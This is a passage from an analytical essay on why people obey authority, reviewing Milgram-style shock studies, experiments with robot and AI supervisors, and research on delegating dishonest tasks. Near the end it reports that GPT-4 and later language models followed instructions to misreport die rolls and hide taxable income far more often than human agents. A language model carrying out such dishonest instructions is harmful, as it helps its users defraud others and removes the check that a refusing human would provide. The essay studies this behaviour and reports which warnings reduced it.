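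Grzyb and Dolinski reply that participants answered after the session, when they had time to blame themselves, and may have felt differently while giving the shocks. That is fair, but obedient participants also had a motive to blame the experimenter. Some avoided blame by putting it on the learner rather than on anyone in authority. Scientific American quotes one who was "disgusted" when the learner stopped cooperating and who told him to answer and get it over with.

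Emilie Caspar, a neuroscientist at Ghent University, has tried to measure people's sense of control without asking them about it. When people press a key and hear a beep a moment later, they tend to judge the delay as shorter than it was. Many researchers take this effect, called temporal binding, as a sign that people feel they caused the beep. In 2016 Caspar and her colleagues reported that the effect was weaker in people acting on orders. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) had volunteers take turns as commander, agent and victim. Agents who gave painful shocks under instruction again showed less binding than agents who chose freely.

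This is the best evidence for the agentic state, since participants would hardly know how to adjust their time estimates to look better. It is less certain what temporal binding measures. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* (2022) cites experiments that found comparable binding when people intended neither the action nor its effect. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* (2024) describes research that ties binding to cause and effect instead of intention. Binding also falls somewhat when people follow instructions in a task that harms nobody, so part of the drop may come from not getting to choose.

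### Real shocks in Ghent

Caspar's method avoids the old question of whether participants believed in the shocks, because the shocks are real. The latest study to use it, *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms* (Le and Caspar, 2026), tested 70 people in pairs of strangers. The experimenter first raised the current for each person to a mildly painful level that the person agreed to take up to 96 times. One person in each pair then sat with electrodes on one hand, while the other watched that hand on live video from a separate room and could see it twitch with each shock. They swapped roles halfway through.

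On each of 96 trials, the person at the controls heard "Give a shock" or "Don't give a shock" through headphones, then saw two buttons, one for a shock and one for no shock. Sixty-four of the orders were to shock. The orders were recordings, but participants thought the experimenter was speaking to them. Participants knew they could leave the experiment at any time, but nobody told them outright that they could disobey an order. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (2025), by contrast, the experimenter told officer cadets that they didn't have to follow his instructions. The cadets earned five cents for every shock they gave.

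The people in Ghent refused on 22.4 percent of all trials, or about a third of the orders to shock. They underestimated the delay before the beep by about 108 milliseconds when they refused, compared with about 77 milliseconds when they obeyed an order to shock. Le and Caspar conclude that refusing a harmful order may restore a person's feeling of control.

Their third figure makes this doubtful. People who obeyed an order not to shock underestimated the delay by about 100 milliseconds, which didn't differ significantly from the result for refusing. Binding was therefore weaker when people gave a shock, but not whenever they obeyed. The shock also made the victim's hand twitch just before the beep, which could distort participants' estimates of the delay. Separating the effect of obeying from that of shocking would require many trials in which participants gave shocks against orders, which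 they seldom did.

The participants' ratings of their own responsibility are no clearer. These averaged 71 out of 100 at the end of their turn, which is high for people who had followed most of their orders. Those who felt more responsible refused more often, as Milgram's theory predicts. But this correlation was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests, and it only just reached significance in an exploratory model (p = .048). People who had given many shocks may also have played down their responsibility afterwards. According to Le and Caspar, people who obeyed orders to kill live bugs in *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* (2023) still felt highly responsible.

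A firmer result is that people who scored higher on respect for authority refused less often. The correlation (−0.41) held after the correction. This suggests that deference to authority is related to obedience, but it doesn't show that anyone stopped feeling responsible.

### Teachers and examiners

Grzyb and Dolinski tried to change how responsible people felt instead of measuring it. They argue that Milgram's "teacher" was really an examiner, who punished the learner's mistakes but had done nothing to cause them. Half of their 80 participants played this usual role. The others first spent about eight minutes teaching the learner eight pairs of syllables, until he answered quickly and without errors. Grzyb and Dolinski expected those who had taught the learner to feel partly responsible for his mistakes, and so to obey less.

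Nine of the 40 people who had taught the learner refused before the tenth switch, compared with four of the 40 examiners. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance. The odds of refusing were 2.6 times as high for the teachers, with a 95 percent interval from 0.73 to 9.3. A Bayesian analysis of the same counts favored no difference by about seven to one, though Grzyb and Dolinski describe it as not fully conclusive. They put more weight on how often the experimenter had to prod participants to continue, which was significantly more often for the teachers (p = .025).

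Even if teaching made people more reluctant, responsibility may not be the reason. The researchers didn't ask participants how responsible they felt. Eight minutes of working together may have created a bond with the learner, which would fit engaged followership just as well. The teachers had also watched him answer every question correctly, so when he then made ten mistakes in 34 questions, they had more reason than the examiners to think the shocks were making him perform worse, or that something odd was going on.

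### Engaged followership

In *Working Toward the Experimenter*, Reicher, Haslam and Smith (2012) explain obedience as engaged followership. They argue that people went on when they identified with the experimenter and the scientific community, and stopped when they identified with the learner and the wider public. They gave raters descriptions of different versions of Milgram's experiment and asked how strongly a participant in each would identify with each side. Obedience was higher in the versions where the raters expected more identification with the experimenter, and lower where they expected more with the learner.

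The raters were mostly academic social psychologists and first-year psychology students, and many of the psychologists presumably knew which of Milgram's versions had produced high obedience. Le and Caspar add that the researchers told the raters beforehand that identification with the experimenter was high in Milgram's original study. The ratings also can't separate this explanation from its rivals, because an experimenter who leaves the room is harder to identify with but also has less authority and is easier to defy.

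Grzyb and Dolinski found that the experts expected participants in the new baseline condition to identify more with the learner than with the experimenter, yet 26 of the 40 men went to 450 volts. This is compatible with the correlation, which only requires the versions to fall in roughly the right order, but it counts against the simple idea that people side with whomever they identify with more.

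*'Happy to have been of service'* (Haslam, Reicher and colleagues, 2015) uses letters and comments from Milgram's own participants, held in the Yale archive, to argue that they were engaged followers. Milgram had considered this idea, writing in a private notebook that participants came "to contribute to an important scientific enterprise" and not to form a relationship with the learner. But people who have just learned what they did in the name of science have good reason to say that the science was worth it.

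Interviews held minutes after the sessions give the idea limited support. *Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) reports that 11 of 46 participants said without prompting that they had given the shocks because the experiment was important. That was probably a real reason for some of them, but too few mentioned it for it to be the whole explanation.

### The order that nobody followed

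The best-known argument against the agentic state is that people who hand their judgment over to authority would be expected to obey a clear order, yet participants refused the clearest one they were given. Of the four prods, only the fourth, "You have no other choice, you must go on," is plainly an order. *In Their Own Words* (Burger, Girgis and Manning, 2011) examines what participants said during Burger's repeat of the experiment and reports that 64 percent continued after the first prod, 46 percent after the second, 10 percent after the third and none after the fourth.

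The fixed order of the prods makes this pattern hard to interpret. As in Milgram's sessions, only people who had already refused three times heard the fourth prod, so much the same pattern could appear even if all four prods were equally persuasive.

Suppose that 100 people hesitate. Twenty are determined to stop, and each of the other 80 has a 75 percent chance of going on after any prod. Sixty people continue after the first prod. Of the 40 who remain, 20 are determined to stop and 15 of the other 20 continue after the second prod, a rate of 38 percent. The rate falls to 15 percent after the third prod and 4 percent after the fourth, which would often show up as zero in a small study. These figures are close to the real ones, even though the example assumes that orders and requests have the same effect.

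Haslam, Reicher and Birney, in *Nothing by mere authority* (2014), ran an experiment to get around this problem. (This is Alexander Haslam; Nick Haslam led the statistical synthesis of Milgram's versions.) They recruited 100 people online and showed them 30 pictures of groups, starting with the Ku Klux Klan and ending with a family walking in a park. Participants had to pick a negative word, such as "lazy" or "cruel", for every group, so the task became more unpleasant as the groups became nicer. After each picture, they saw a prod and could click to continue or stop. Each person saw only one of the four prods.

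| Prod | Continued in Burger's study | Invented example with equal prods | Online: finished all 30 pictures | Online: average stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please continue | 64% | 60% | 24% | 21.7 |
| The experiment requires that you continue | 46% | 38% | 64% | 26.9 |
| It is absolutely essential that you continue | 10% | 15% | 56% | 23.0 |
| You have no other choice, you must go on | 0% | 4% | 44% | 19.5 |

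With the sequence removed, the order no longer failed completely. Eleven of the 25 people who saw it finished the task, compared with six of the 25 who saw the polite request, though chance could explain the gap. But people given the order stopped earliest on average. Those given the appeal to the experiment's needs were the most likely to finish and continued longest on average, which Haslam and his co-authors see as support for engaged followership.

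The experiment modestly supports the view that appeals to science kept participants going. In a separate test, people judged the same prod to be both the strongest appeal to science and the strongest justification for going on, so the experiment can't show whether science mattered or whether people simply want a reason. The order, "You have no other choice," was also at a disadvantage because it appeared right above a button for stopping. Nobody suffered if a participant called a family lazy, so the task had no learner competing for participants' loyalty.

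Grzyb and Dolinski have another explanation for the fourth prod's failure in the laboratory. The experimenter had promised participants they could withdraw at any time, so telling them they had no choice broke the agreement. This explanation fits Burger's participants, who had heard repeatedly that they could leave, better than Milgram's, who had heard only that they could keep the money.

The zero percent result is therefore weak evidence against the agentic state. It shows that a blunt order rarely gets people to continue after they have already refused three times, which most theories would predict.

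### Does the cause matter?

Birney and colleagues tested engaged followership more directly by changing how worthy the research seemed. Using the same picture task, they told some participants that it would advance neuroscience and others that it would advance social science. They expected people to go further for neuroscience, which the public tends to regard as the more serious science.

In the first study, 198 postgraduate students completed an average of 22.8 pictures for neuroscience and 18.1 for social science. The second study used paid volunteers from the general public, and the averages were closer, at 27.5 and 25.8. Those figures leave out 124 of the 520 people because their comments didn't clearly show that they had understood the task. With everyone included, the effect disappeared.

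The third study, with 382 people, found no difference. Birney and colleagues suggest that the COVID-19 pandemic had raised the standing of social science by the time they collected the data in December 2020. Consistent with this, participants rated the two sciences as equally important. But Birney and colleagues proposed this explanation after the fact, and the earlier studies didn't ask about importance, so nobody can tell whether the ratings had changed.

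If the pandemic was to blame, people who saw the study as more scientific should still have gone further. A fourth study tested this with 306 people. The correlation between how scientific they found the study and how many pictures they completed was 0.01, or almost zero. Birney and colleagues instead emphasize an indirect link, in which people who found the study scientific were happier to have taken part, and happier people completed more pictures. However, participants answered these questions after finishing or quitting, and someone who quits in disgust is unlikely to report being happy to have taken part.

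The Polish team's experiment adds to the doubts about engaged followership, since calling the study marketing research didn't significantly reduce obedience. Le and Caspar think participants might identify with whatever project they join. That may be true, but if they identify with any project, engaged followership no longer predicts when they will refuse.

Le and Caspar tested the personal side of the theory in Ghent. After both turns, participants filled in a questionnaire about how closely they identified with the experimenter, which included statements such as "I feel strong ties with this experimenter". The researchers split them at the middle score into a low group of 34 and a high group of 36. Identification had no significant effect on refusal (p = .780), and a Bayesian analysis favored no difference by about five to one.

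The low group's refusal rate across trials was about 2 percentage points higher, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 10 points lower to 13 points higher. This is evidence against a strong effect, but a moderate one is still possible. Le and Caspar had planned their sample to detect a very large difference. With groups of this size, they had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the true one was about 16 points or more.

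Splitting participants at the middle score weakened the test further, because it treats someone just above the middle the same as someone with the highest score. For typical scores, this loses about as much information as discarding a third of the participants. Even the low group averaged 4.5 on a seven-point scale, so the test compared moderate with strong identification and included few people who disliked the experimenter.

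Another weakness is that Le and Caspar asked about identification after the shocks, but this probably biased the results in the theory's favor. People who had obeyed could have justified it by saying that they felt close to the experimenter, which would create a link between identification and obedience even if identification had no influence. Le and Caspar still found no link. An earlier study by Caspar's group did find one, but it was no longer significant once the analysis included other factors.

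A better reply from supporters of engaged followership is that Le and Caspar may have measured the wrong thing, because they asked about the experimenter as a person. In the picture experiment, people identified strongly with psychological science but only weakly with the researchers. Alexander Haslam and his colleagues therefore argue that participants follow the experimenter as a representative of science, whatever they feel about him personally. But measures of identification with the scientific cause haven't done much better than Le and Caspar's, as the correlation of 0.01 shows.

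### Finding a way to stop

The remaining explanation is that participants may have wanted to stop but found it painfully awkward to defy a man sitting a few feet away. They need not have felt like instruments or believed in the project. Milgram wrote that a participant feared appearing "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if he broke off. Burger (2011), in *Alive and well after all these years*, likewise argues that the situation made it difficult to do anything except follow the instructions.

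Grzyb and Dolinski report a recent analysis by Künstler, who sorted Milgram's versions by whether stopping meant confronting the experimenter. An average of 54.6 percent of participants went to the end in versions where it did, compared with 11.3 percent in the others. The gap has more than one possible cause. People can usually avoid a confrontation when the experimenter is away, gives no firm orders or disagrees with a colleague, but his authority is also weaker in these situations, so Milgram could have predicted the same result.

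The telephone version provides better evidence, because some participants gave weaker shocks than ordered and lied about it. A person in an agentic state would have followed the order, and someone devoted to the research wouldn't have falsified its results. These participants had judged for themselves that the shocks were wrong, but preferred to lie to the experimenter rather than argue with him.

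Participants with the experimenter in the room had no such way out. Kaposi and Sumeghy's idea that participants were trapped also fits this explanation, though stress may explain much of what they found.

Burger, Girgis and Manning found that concern for the learner made people reluctant but didn't always lead them to refuse. A sense of personal responsibility mattered more. This fits a person who would like to stop but feels the decision isn't his. According to The Psychologist, they concluded that Milgram's results show less about obedience than about how certain situations make people act out of character.

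But difficulty in stopping can't fully explain why participants went on, because many people also obey when stopping is easy. In Ghent, participants could refuse an order by pressing a button, without any conversation, and they still followed about two-thirds of the orders to shock. In the four picture studies, 61 percent of people reached the last picture although every page had a stop button. The harm in both cases was far milder than in Milgram's laboratory, so the effort of refusing may matter more when people badly want to stop. A good test would give half the participants in a shortened shock experiment a button that ends the session immediately, without anyone questioning them.

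The third premise holds only in a weaker form than Milgram gave it. Participants did defer to the experimenter's judgment on one important matter, whether the shocks would do lasting harm. But there is little good evidence that they stopped feeling responsible, and those who cheated when the experimenter gave instructions by telephone had clearly kept their own opinion. Devotion to science probably motivated some people, but experiments on it have found small or inconsistent effects. The awkwardness of stopping best explains why people protested but carried on, though researchers have tested this explanation least directly.

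### If the authority were an AI

None of these experiments put an AI in charge, so the following predictions and remedies are inferences from each explanation.

If people obey because they stop feeling responsible, they should follow an AI's harmful instructions most readily when their own part seems small and nobody has said who is responsible for the result. An AI could weaken their sense of responsibility more than a human boss does, because an employee can picture a manager taking the blame, while "the system decided" may leave everyone feeling that nobody made the decision. But some people may find it absurd to blame software and so still feel responsible themselves.

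The remedy would be to name the person responsible for each decision, tell them beforehand that they are responsible, and show them how the decision affects others. For example, a hospital could put a doctor's name on every AI-recommended discharge. Unless the doctor has the time and power to refuse, though, this gives the hospital someone to blame without making patients safer.

Some people may welcome a machine's instruction as an excuse. In *When Humans Obey AI*, a chatbot told participants to cheat in a dice game, and those who scored higher on a questionnaire about obedience to AI were more dishonest. But high scorers also tended to have manipulative or callous traits, so some of them may have wanted to cheat anyway. In that case, making clear that they are responsible might do more good than telling them to trust the AI less.

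Engaged followership suggests that the AI's purpose matters more than its authority. People should go further for a system they think is helping to cure cancer than for the same system selling advertisements, even if the instructions are identical. Warnings about blind obedience would not apply to these people, because they have reasons for what they are doing. An organization would do better to explain in training that refusing a harmful instruction also serves the purpose. For example, a laboratory technician who halts an AI-run drug trial over a dangerous dose is protecting the trial.

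If participants went on mainly because stopping was difficult, people using an AI at home should rarely obey it against their will. Workers should do so much more often if refusing means arguing with the AI, explaining themselves to a manager and perhaps losing pay. An AI that politely answers every objection and then repeats the request would be especially hard to refuse, even if it never gave a direct order.

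If this explanation is right, the remedy is a stop control that works immediately and doesn't require a reason. The action would pause while someone other than the worker decided what to do next. The system would also have to accept the worker's first refusal instead of trying again to persuade them. A company could compare the remedies by giving some teams a stop control, some a named decision-maker and some a clearer statement of purpose. It could then plant a harmful instruction as a test and count how often each team refused it.

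## Do people carry out orders from robots and AI supervisors?

The fourth premise is that AI systems have, or will have, the kind of authority that Milgram's experimenter had. The direct test is to have a machine act as the experimenter for one group and a human for another, then compare how many people obey each. Several laboratories have done this since 2013, mostly with small robots and boring tasks.

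### A dull task and a small robot

For *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues needed a harmless task that people would want to quit. They asked volunteers at the University of Manitoba to change file extensions from .jpg to .png by hand for up to 80 minutes, in batches that grew from 10 files to 5,000. The researchers told the volunteers they needed the data for a machine-learning system. They also told them, twice aloud and once in writing, that they could leave whenever they liked.

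Young and Cormier (2014), in *Can Robots Be Managers, Too?*, describe an experiment in which one group took orders from a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat and the other from Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice. When a participant tried to quit, the experimenter used up to four prods, from "Please continue. We need more data" to "The experiment requires that you continue", and went back to the mildest if the participant tried to quit again. With the human experimenter, 86 percent of participants stayed to the end, compared with 46 percent with the robot.

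Participants argued with the robot and proposed compromises, though Young and Cormier had expected people to ignore it. Many kept renaming files despite their objections, including some who said afterwards that they had thought the robot might be broken.

The percentages are consistent with 12 of 14 people obeying the human and 6 of 13 obeying the robot. With groups this small, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 65 percentage points. The human probably had more authority, but the experiment can't show whether the difference was slight or very large.

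The comparison between the robot and the human was also slightly uneven. A hidden operator in the next room controlled the robot, and IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes the researchers as saying that its replies were less varied than the human's. That gave the human an advantage in any argument. But Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It* reports that some participants realized someone was controlling the robot, so they may have been obeying that person.

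*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) avoids both problems. The human and robot coaches used the same fixed sentences and ignored any question the script didn't cover, and the robots had no hidden operator. Sixty people practised finding hostile vehicles in blurry radar images until they felt ready for a test. The first four times they asked to move on, the coach urged them to keep practising, and the fifth request ended the session.

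After first asking to move on, people practised for another 21.5 minutes on average with the human coach. They practised for less than 10 minutes with a Nao or a modified Roomba, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner. The researchers then repeated the experiment with US Air Force Academy cadets, who train under a strict chain of command, and added a robot about six feet tall. The cadets also complied less with the robots than with the human. This is better evidence than the Manitoba result that people obey humans more than robots, because the human and the robots said exactly the same things, so the difference can't be due to the human arguing better.

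In *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, the Manitoba group (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) compared the Nao with a disc-shaped robot and a computer server that made sounds and flashed lights. Half the participants obeyed the server and 38 percent obeyed the disc. The figures for the Nao and the human, 46 and 86 percent, match those from 2013, and Cormier is an author of both papers. These figures probably come from the same sessions, so they shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

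Geiskkovitch and colleagues found that neither the machine's body nor whether people thought it was acting on its own affected obedience, but their groups were too small to rule out either effect. People obeyed a box with lights about as much as a robot with a face, which suggests that the robot's resemblance to a person was probably not why they obeyed it.

A Polish repeat by Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, found a smaller gap using the same file-renaming task and Pepper, a larger humanoid robot. Sixty-three percent of participants obeyed the robot and 75 percent obeyed the human. A 12-point difference can easily arise by chance. An experiment needs about 230 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting one that size.

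Participants also did less work for Pepper. According to SWPS University, where the researchers work, participants renamed an average of 224 files under the robot and 355 under the human, and took an average of 82 seconds per file under the robot and 23 under the human. At 82 seconds each, 224 files would take more than five hours, so a few people who had almost stopped working probably raised the average time. Like the participants in Milgram's telephone version who secretly gave weaker shocks, they avoided a confrontation without really doing what they were told. In the radar experiment, however, people spent about as long on each image, and were about as accurate, with a robot coach as with a human one.

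### Shocks on a robot's instructions

The argument about AI concerns harmful orders, and renaming files is tedious but harmless. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) reports an experiment using the shortened Polish shock procedure, in which 20 people took orders from a robot and 20 from a human professor. In each group, 18 people pressed all ten switches and two refused to continue. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, the two who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth switches, and the two who defied the robot both stopped at the eighth.

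Identical results in groups of 20 don't show that people obey the two authorities equally. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 21 percentage points in the robot's favor to 21 in the professor's. If the professor's true obedience rate was 90 percent, the robot's would have had to be as low as about 47 percent, close to the Nao's rate in Manitoba, for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference. If the robot's true rate was 70 percent, the experiment would have missed the difference about three times in four.

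A difference in obedience would also be hard to detect with this procedure, because about nine in ten people complete it in most versions. People might stop obeying a robot once the learner asks to be let out, but the learner never asks in these sessions.

The experiment does support the narrower claim that most people in a laboratory will give someone what look like painful shocks because a robot tells them to. Maj says that, to the team's knowledge, no earlier study had shown this. The old doubt about whether participants believed the shocks were real applies here too, perhaps more strongly, because a shock experiment run by a robot may seem even more staged than one run by a professor.

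### Whose authority was it?

In all of these studies, a university had put the robot in charge. A participant who kept renaming files for the Nao may have been obeying the robot or the scientists who had left it in charge.

Some of the participants' behavior in the Manitoba experiment suggests that they were deferring to the scientists. When participants insisted on stopping, the robot said it was notifying the lead researcher, and Vice reports that several of them then looked nervous or guilty. One, worried about what a human would think, said "No! Don't tell him that!" and then apologized to the robot for wanting to stop. The researchers also noticed that people sometimes treated a person behind the robot as the real authority. Yet 76 percent of participants said the robot was a legitimate authority, though they found it hard to explain why.

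The same university backed both the human and the robot, so its backing can't explain why people obeyed the human more. It could still explain all of the obedience to the robot.

Giving a robot formal authority doesn't necessarily make it more persuasive. In an experiment by Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat, a Pepper robot tried to change people's answers in attention and memory tasks. It was less persuasive when it controlled their rewards and penalties than when it acted as an equal. As the authority figure, it persuaded about 25 percent of men and 45 percent of women, according to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*. The result counts against the idea that people defer to a machine as soon as someone puts it in charge, although changing an answer isn't the same as obeying an order.

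An experiment that separated the robot's authority from the institution's would need controls that these studies lacked. One group could read the same prods as plain text on a screen, to show how much of the effect comes from the words alone. The experiment would also need to vary who stands behind the robot. Half the participants could be told that the university had appointed it to run the session, and half that a student had built it as a hobby and was trying it out. A human experimenter could be introduced in the same two ways. If the authority is the robot's own, participants should still obey it when they believe the university hasn't appointed it.

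The third is a conflict between the two. Partway through, a researcher could tell participants that the team had enough data and they could go, while the robot told them to continue. Nearly everyone would presumably leave, but if many stayed, that would be striking evidence that the robot had authority of its own.

The researchers would also have to keep human staff at the same distance in every group, since Dolinski found that people obey more when the experimenter is physically present. And they would need far more participants. Detecting a drop in obedience from 60 to 45 percent when the robot loses its backing takes about 170 people in each group. Showing that obedience drops 15 points more for the robot than for the human takes about 340 people in each of four groups.

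Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) moved the shock procedure out of the university and found no significant effect. A human still gave the orders, so their finding doesn't settle the question for robots.

The source of an AI supervisor's authority may make little difference to whether workers obey it, because the employer always backs the system. It does matter, though, for remedying excessive obedience. A clear statement from management that staff may overrule the system should help a good deal if people are obeying the employer, but might do very little if they are deferring to the machine itself.

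### Unethical instructions from an AI supervisor

Office experiments usually describe the AI supervisor in writing instead of building one. *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023) reports four such experiments with 1,701 participants in total. Participants consistently followed unethical instructions from an AI supervisor less than those from a human one. The fourth experiment found the same when participants' choices affected their actual pay.

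Lanz and colleagues think perceived mind, the extent to which people believe the supervisor can think and feel, explains the difference. Their first experiment supported this statistically. They then compared two AI supervisors that differed in how much mind they seemed to have, and two human supervisors that differed in the same way. Personal characteristics also mattered, including age and a general tendency to comply without objecting.

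This is the best evidence against the fourth premise in today's workplaces, but it is less reassuring about future workplaces. If people resist an AI because it seems mindless, they may resist less as systems get better at conversation. Companies also have commercial reasons to make their systems seem friendly and understanding.

Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors*, tested instead whether people follow an AI's advice to do something good. In six online experiments in China, nearly 1,500 people imagined working for a company. They said how much they would give to a good cause, read a recommendation from a human or an AI supervisor, and then answered again. In one scenario, the supervisor suggested giving 5,600 yuan of a 10,000-yuan bonus to a colleague in trouble.

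Xu and colleagues measured how far people moved toward the recommendation:

(final amount − first amount) ÷ (recommended amount − first amount)

Someone who first offered 1,000 yuan and then 3,300 has moved 2,300 of the 4,600 yuan between the first offer and the recommended amount, for a score of 0.5. In each of the five experiments that simply compared the two kinds of supervisor, average scores were higher with the human (0.64 to 1.02 across experiments) than with the AI (0.34 to 0.67). Some of the differences were fragile. The first was barely significant (p = .047), and was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for age, gender and familiarity with AI.

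In both sets of experiments, people followed an AI supervisor less than a human one, whether it told them to do wrong or asked them to do good. This pattern is consistent with the AI having less influence overall, and it suggests that people's resistance isn't especially moral. A company that relies on employees to ignore an AI's bad instructions should expect them to ignore some good ones too, such as a reminder to report a safety problem.

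Xu and colleagues also suggest a different reason for the gap, which is that people worry less about being judged by an AI. In the experiment with the colleague in trouble, the overall measure of perceived mind didn't explain the difference between supervisors, which doesn't fit well with Lanz's account. Worry about judgment explained only about 0.04 of the 0.35 gap, or roughly a ninth.

A later experiment is more persuasive because it directly varied whether participants had reason to worry about how their donation would be judged. Some read that the supervisor would record their donation in a personal evaluation, and others that the evaluation covered only their work. When the donation counted, the average score was 0.72 for the human supervisor and 0.50 for the AI. When it didn't, the scores did not differ significantly. Whether the donation counted also mattered more than who was asking,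 as the average across both supervisors fell from 0.61 to 0.26 when it no longer counted. An AI that writes performance reviews may therefore get considerably more compliance than one that only makes suggestions.

Small changes in presentation helped the AI too. In the last experiment, one AI supervisor introduced itself as "Archie" and wrote in the first person, while a third-person text described another, "CyBer". The scores were 0.62 for Archie, 0.42 for CyBer and 0.72 for a human. This fits Lanz's account better than it fits the worry about judgment, but Archie might just have seemed more likeable.

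Nearly all of this evidence comes from people imagining a job. Milgram's respondents predicted that they would defy the experimenter, and people may also like to think they would stand up to a computer. If so, the scenario studies understate obedience to AI. The radar experiment, which measured what people did, found a gap in the same direction as Lanz and Xu, so the gap probably doesn't result only from asking people to imagine the job.

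People may obey an AI manager less than a human one without protesting its decisions more. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes a simulated workplace with 382 participants, in which an AI manager cut wages by 40 percent without lowering the workers' motivation. The workers put up with a decision they might have disputed with a human boss, although they weren't carrying out an order.

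### Following a robot out of a building

In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people to a meeting room, then set off a fire alarm and filled the hallway with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot when they left the room, although half of them had seen it guide people badly a few minutes earlier.

Science in Poland reports that in a follow-up test, most people followed the robot's suggestion even when it directed them to a dark room with no visible exit. Robinette and colleagues report more cautiously that most people didn't leave the way they had come in. That group includes people who just stood beside the robot and waited.

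It isn't clear that any of the participants were obeying. They weren't reluctant, and in a smoky corridor a guide robot might well have information they lacked. Their behavior is closer to accepting bad advice, though they accepted it even after recently seeing the robot fail. The experiment had no human guide for comparison, so it can't show that people trust a robot as much as a person. Some participants may also have guessed that the fire was part of the study, in which case following the robot carried no risk.

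### When a machine's orders match a human's

| Study | Instruction | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cormier and colleagues | Rename files for 80 minutes | 46% | 86% |
| Maj and colleagues | Rename files | 63% | 75% |
| *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, first experiment | Keep practising | under 10 minutes | 21.5 minutes |
| Xu and colleagues, last experiment | Volunteer more hours | 0.42 (CyBer), 0.62 (Archie) | 0.72 |
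| Grzyb and colleagues | Press ten shock switches | 90% | 90% |
| Suri and colleagues | Wait before taking money | 64.3% | 63.9% |

The human got more compliance than the machine in the first four rows of the table and about the same in the last two. Two other studies also found similar results for humans and machines. Schneeberger and colleagues (2019) gave people up to 18 embarrassing tasks, such as galloping like a horse, and about 45 percent completed them all whether the instructor was an animated character or a human on a video call. *When AI Becomes an Accomplice*, a study by a University of Cologne team, found that advice to be dishonest made people more dishonest whether an AI or a human had written it, while advice to be honest had no effect from either.

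This may be because participants who wanted to stop the file and radar tasks under a human supervisor had to disappoint a person, usually one sitting nearby. Many people find that uncomfortable, and far fewer seem to mind disappointing a robot. Vice reports that participants complained more crudely to the Nao than to the man in the lab coat, sometimes with expletives, and people in the radar study also used strong language when talking back to the robots.

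Where the human had no such advantage, the machine did equally well. The human in Suri's experiment was a stranger on a website who had only chosen a rule. The Cologne advisers only wrote a text. Schneeberger's human instructor was on a screen, and the Polish professor had to keep people going for only ten switches, which nearly everyone presses anyway. This pattern fits the explanation that Milgram's participants went on because stopping was awkward. But this interpretation was made after seeing the results, and the studies differ in too many other ways for it to be more than a good guess.

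If it is right, the fourth premise is weakest for the kind of obedience Milgram studied, where someone wants to stop and the authority has to get them to continue. It is stronger for small requests that people have little reason to refuse, which are much more common at work. The robots in these studies were poor at arguing, so the results may understate what a language model could get people to do.

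### When people give the orders and machines obey

Human workers can act as a check on wrongdoing because they may refuse bad orders, although warnings based on Milgram's experiments usually treat human obedience as the danger. How effective a check they are depends partly on what would replace them.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and language models carry out instructions. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent that would report ten die rolls for them. The writer earned one cent for each point reported, so falsely reporting all sixes paid the most. The researchers gave these instructions to 975 other people and to GPT-4, and paid the human agents a bonus for doing what the writer wanted.

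*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that almost all agents, human and machine, followed requests to be honest. When asked to cheat as much as possible, 42 percent of the human agents complied, compared with 93 percent for the machine. The gap remained when the human and machine agents received each other's instructions, so it wasn't due to the wording.

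The gap widens when a scheme needs several people. Suppose a fraud requires three clerks to falsify their figures, and each decides independently. At the human rate, all three would comply about 7 percent of the time. If the company replaced them with AI agents that behaved like GPT-4 did here, all three would comply about 80 percent of the time. Fraud would become more likely because the company had removed people who might have refused, even if its leaders were no more dishonest than before.

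People may refuse instructions less often in a real office than in this experiment. The instructions came from a stranger with no authority over the person asked to follow them, and refusing cost only a small bonus. An employee who refuses a manager's instructions may lose their job.

People can also refuse an order only in part. Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a tax game, in which hiding income took money away from the Red Cross. When asked to declare nothing, 26 percent of the human agents complied fully, compared with 61 percent of the machine's responses. But the humans were no more likely to refuse outright, since the share that declared everything was 35 percent for both. The other 39 percent of the humans hid part of the income, which the machine rarely did.

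Delegating can also weaken the restraint of the person giving the order. When people reported die rolls themselves, 95 percent were honest. When they instead instructed a machine by setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15 percent chose full accuracy. The dial let them ask for cheating without saying so, and the effect mostly disappeared when they gave written instructions. People in the die-roll task then showed no clear tendency to ask a machine for more cheating than they asked of a human, and in the tax game the difference was about 2 percentage points of declared income.

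Added safeguards can also make AI models less likely to follow instructions to cheat. Köbis and colleagues tested several warnings on GPT-4 and three newer models, all released in 2023 or 2024, so current systems may behave differently. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity did little to stop the newer models from cheating at dice. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls worked best. It was more effective at the end of the user's instructions than in the developer's background instructions, but a user who wants the model to cheat has no reason to add it.

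## Overreliance: what it is, how it is measured and when deference is reasonable

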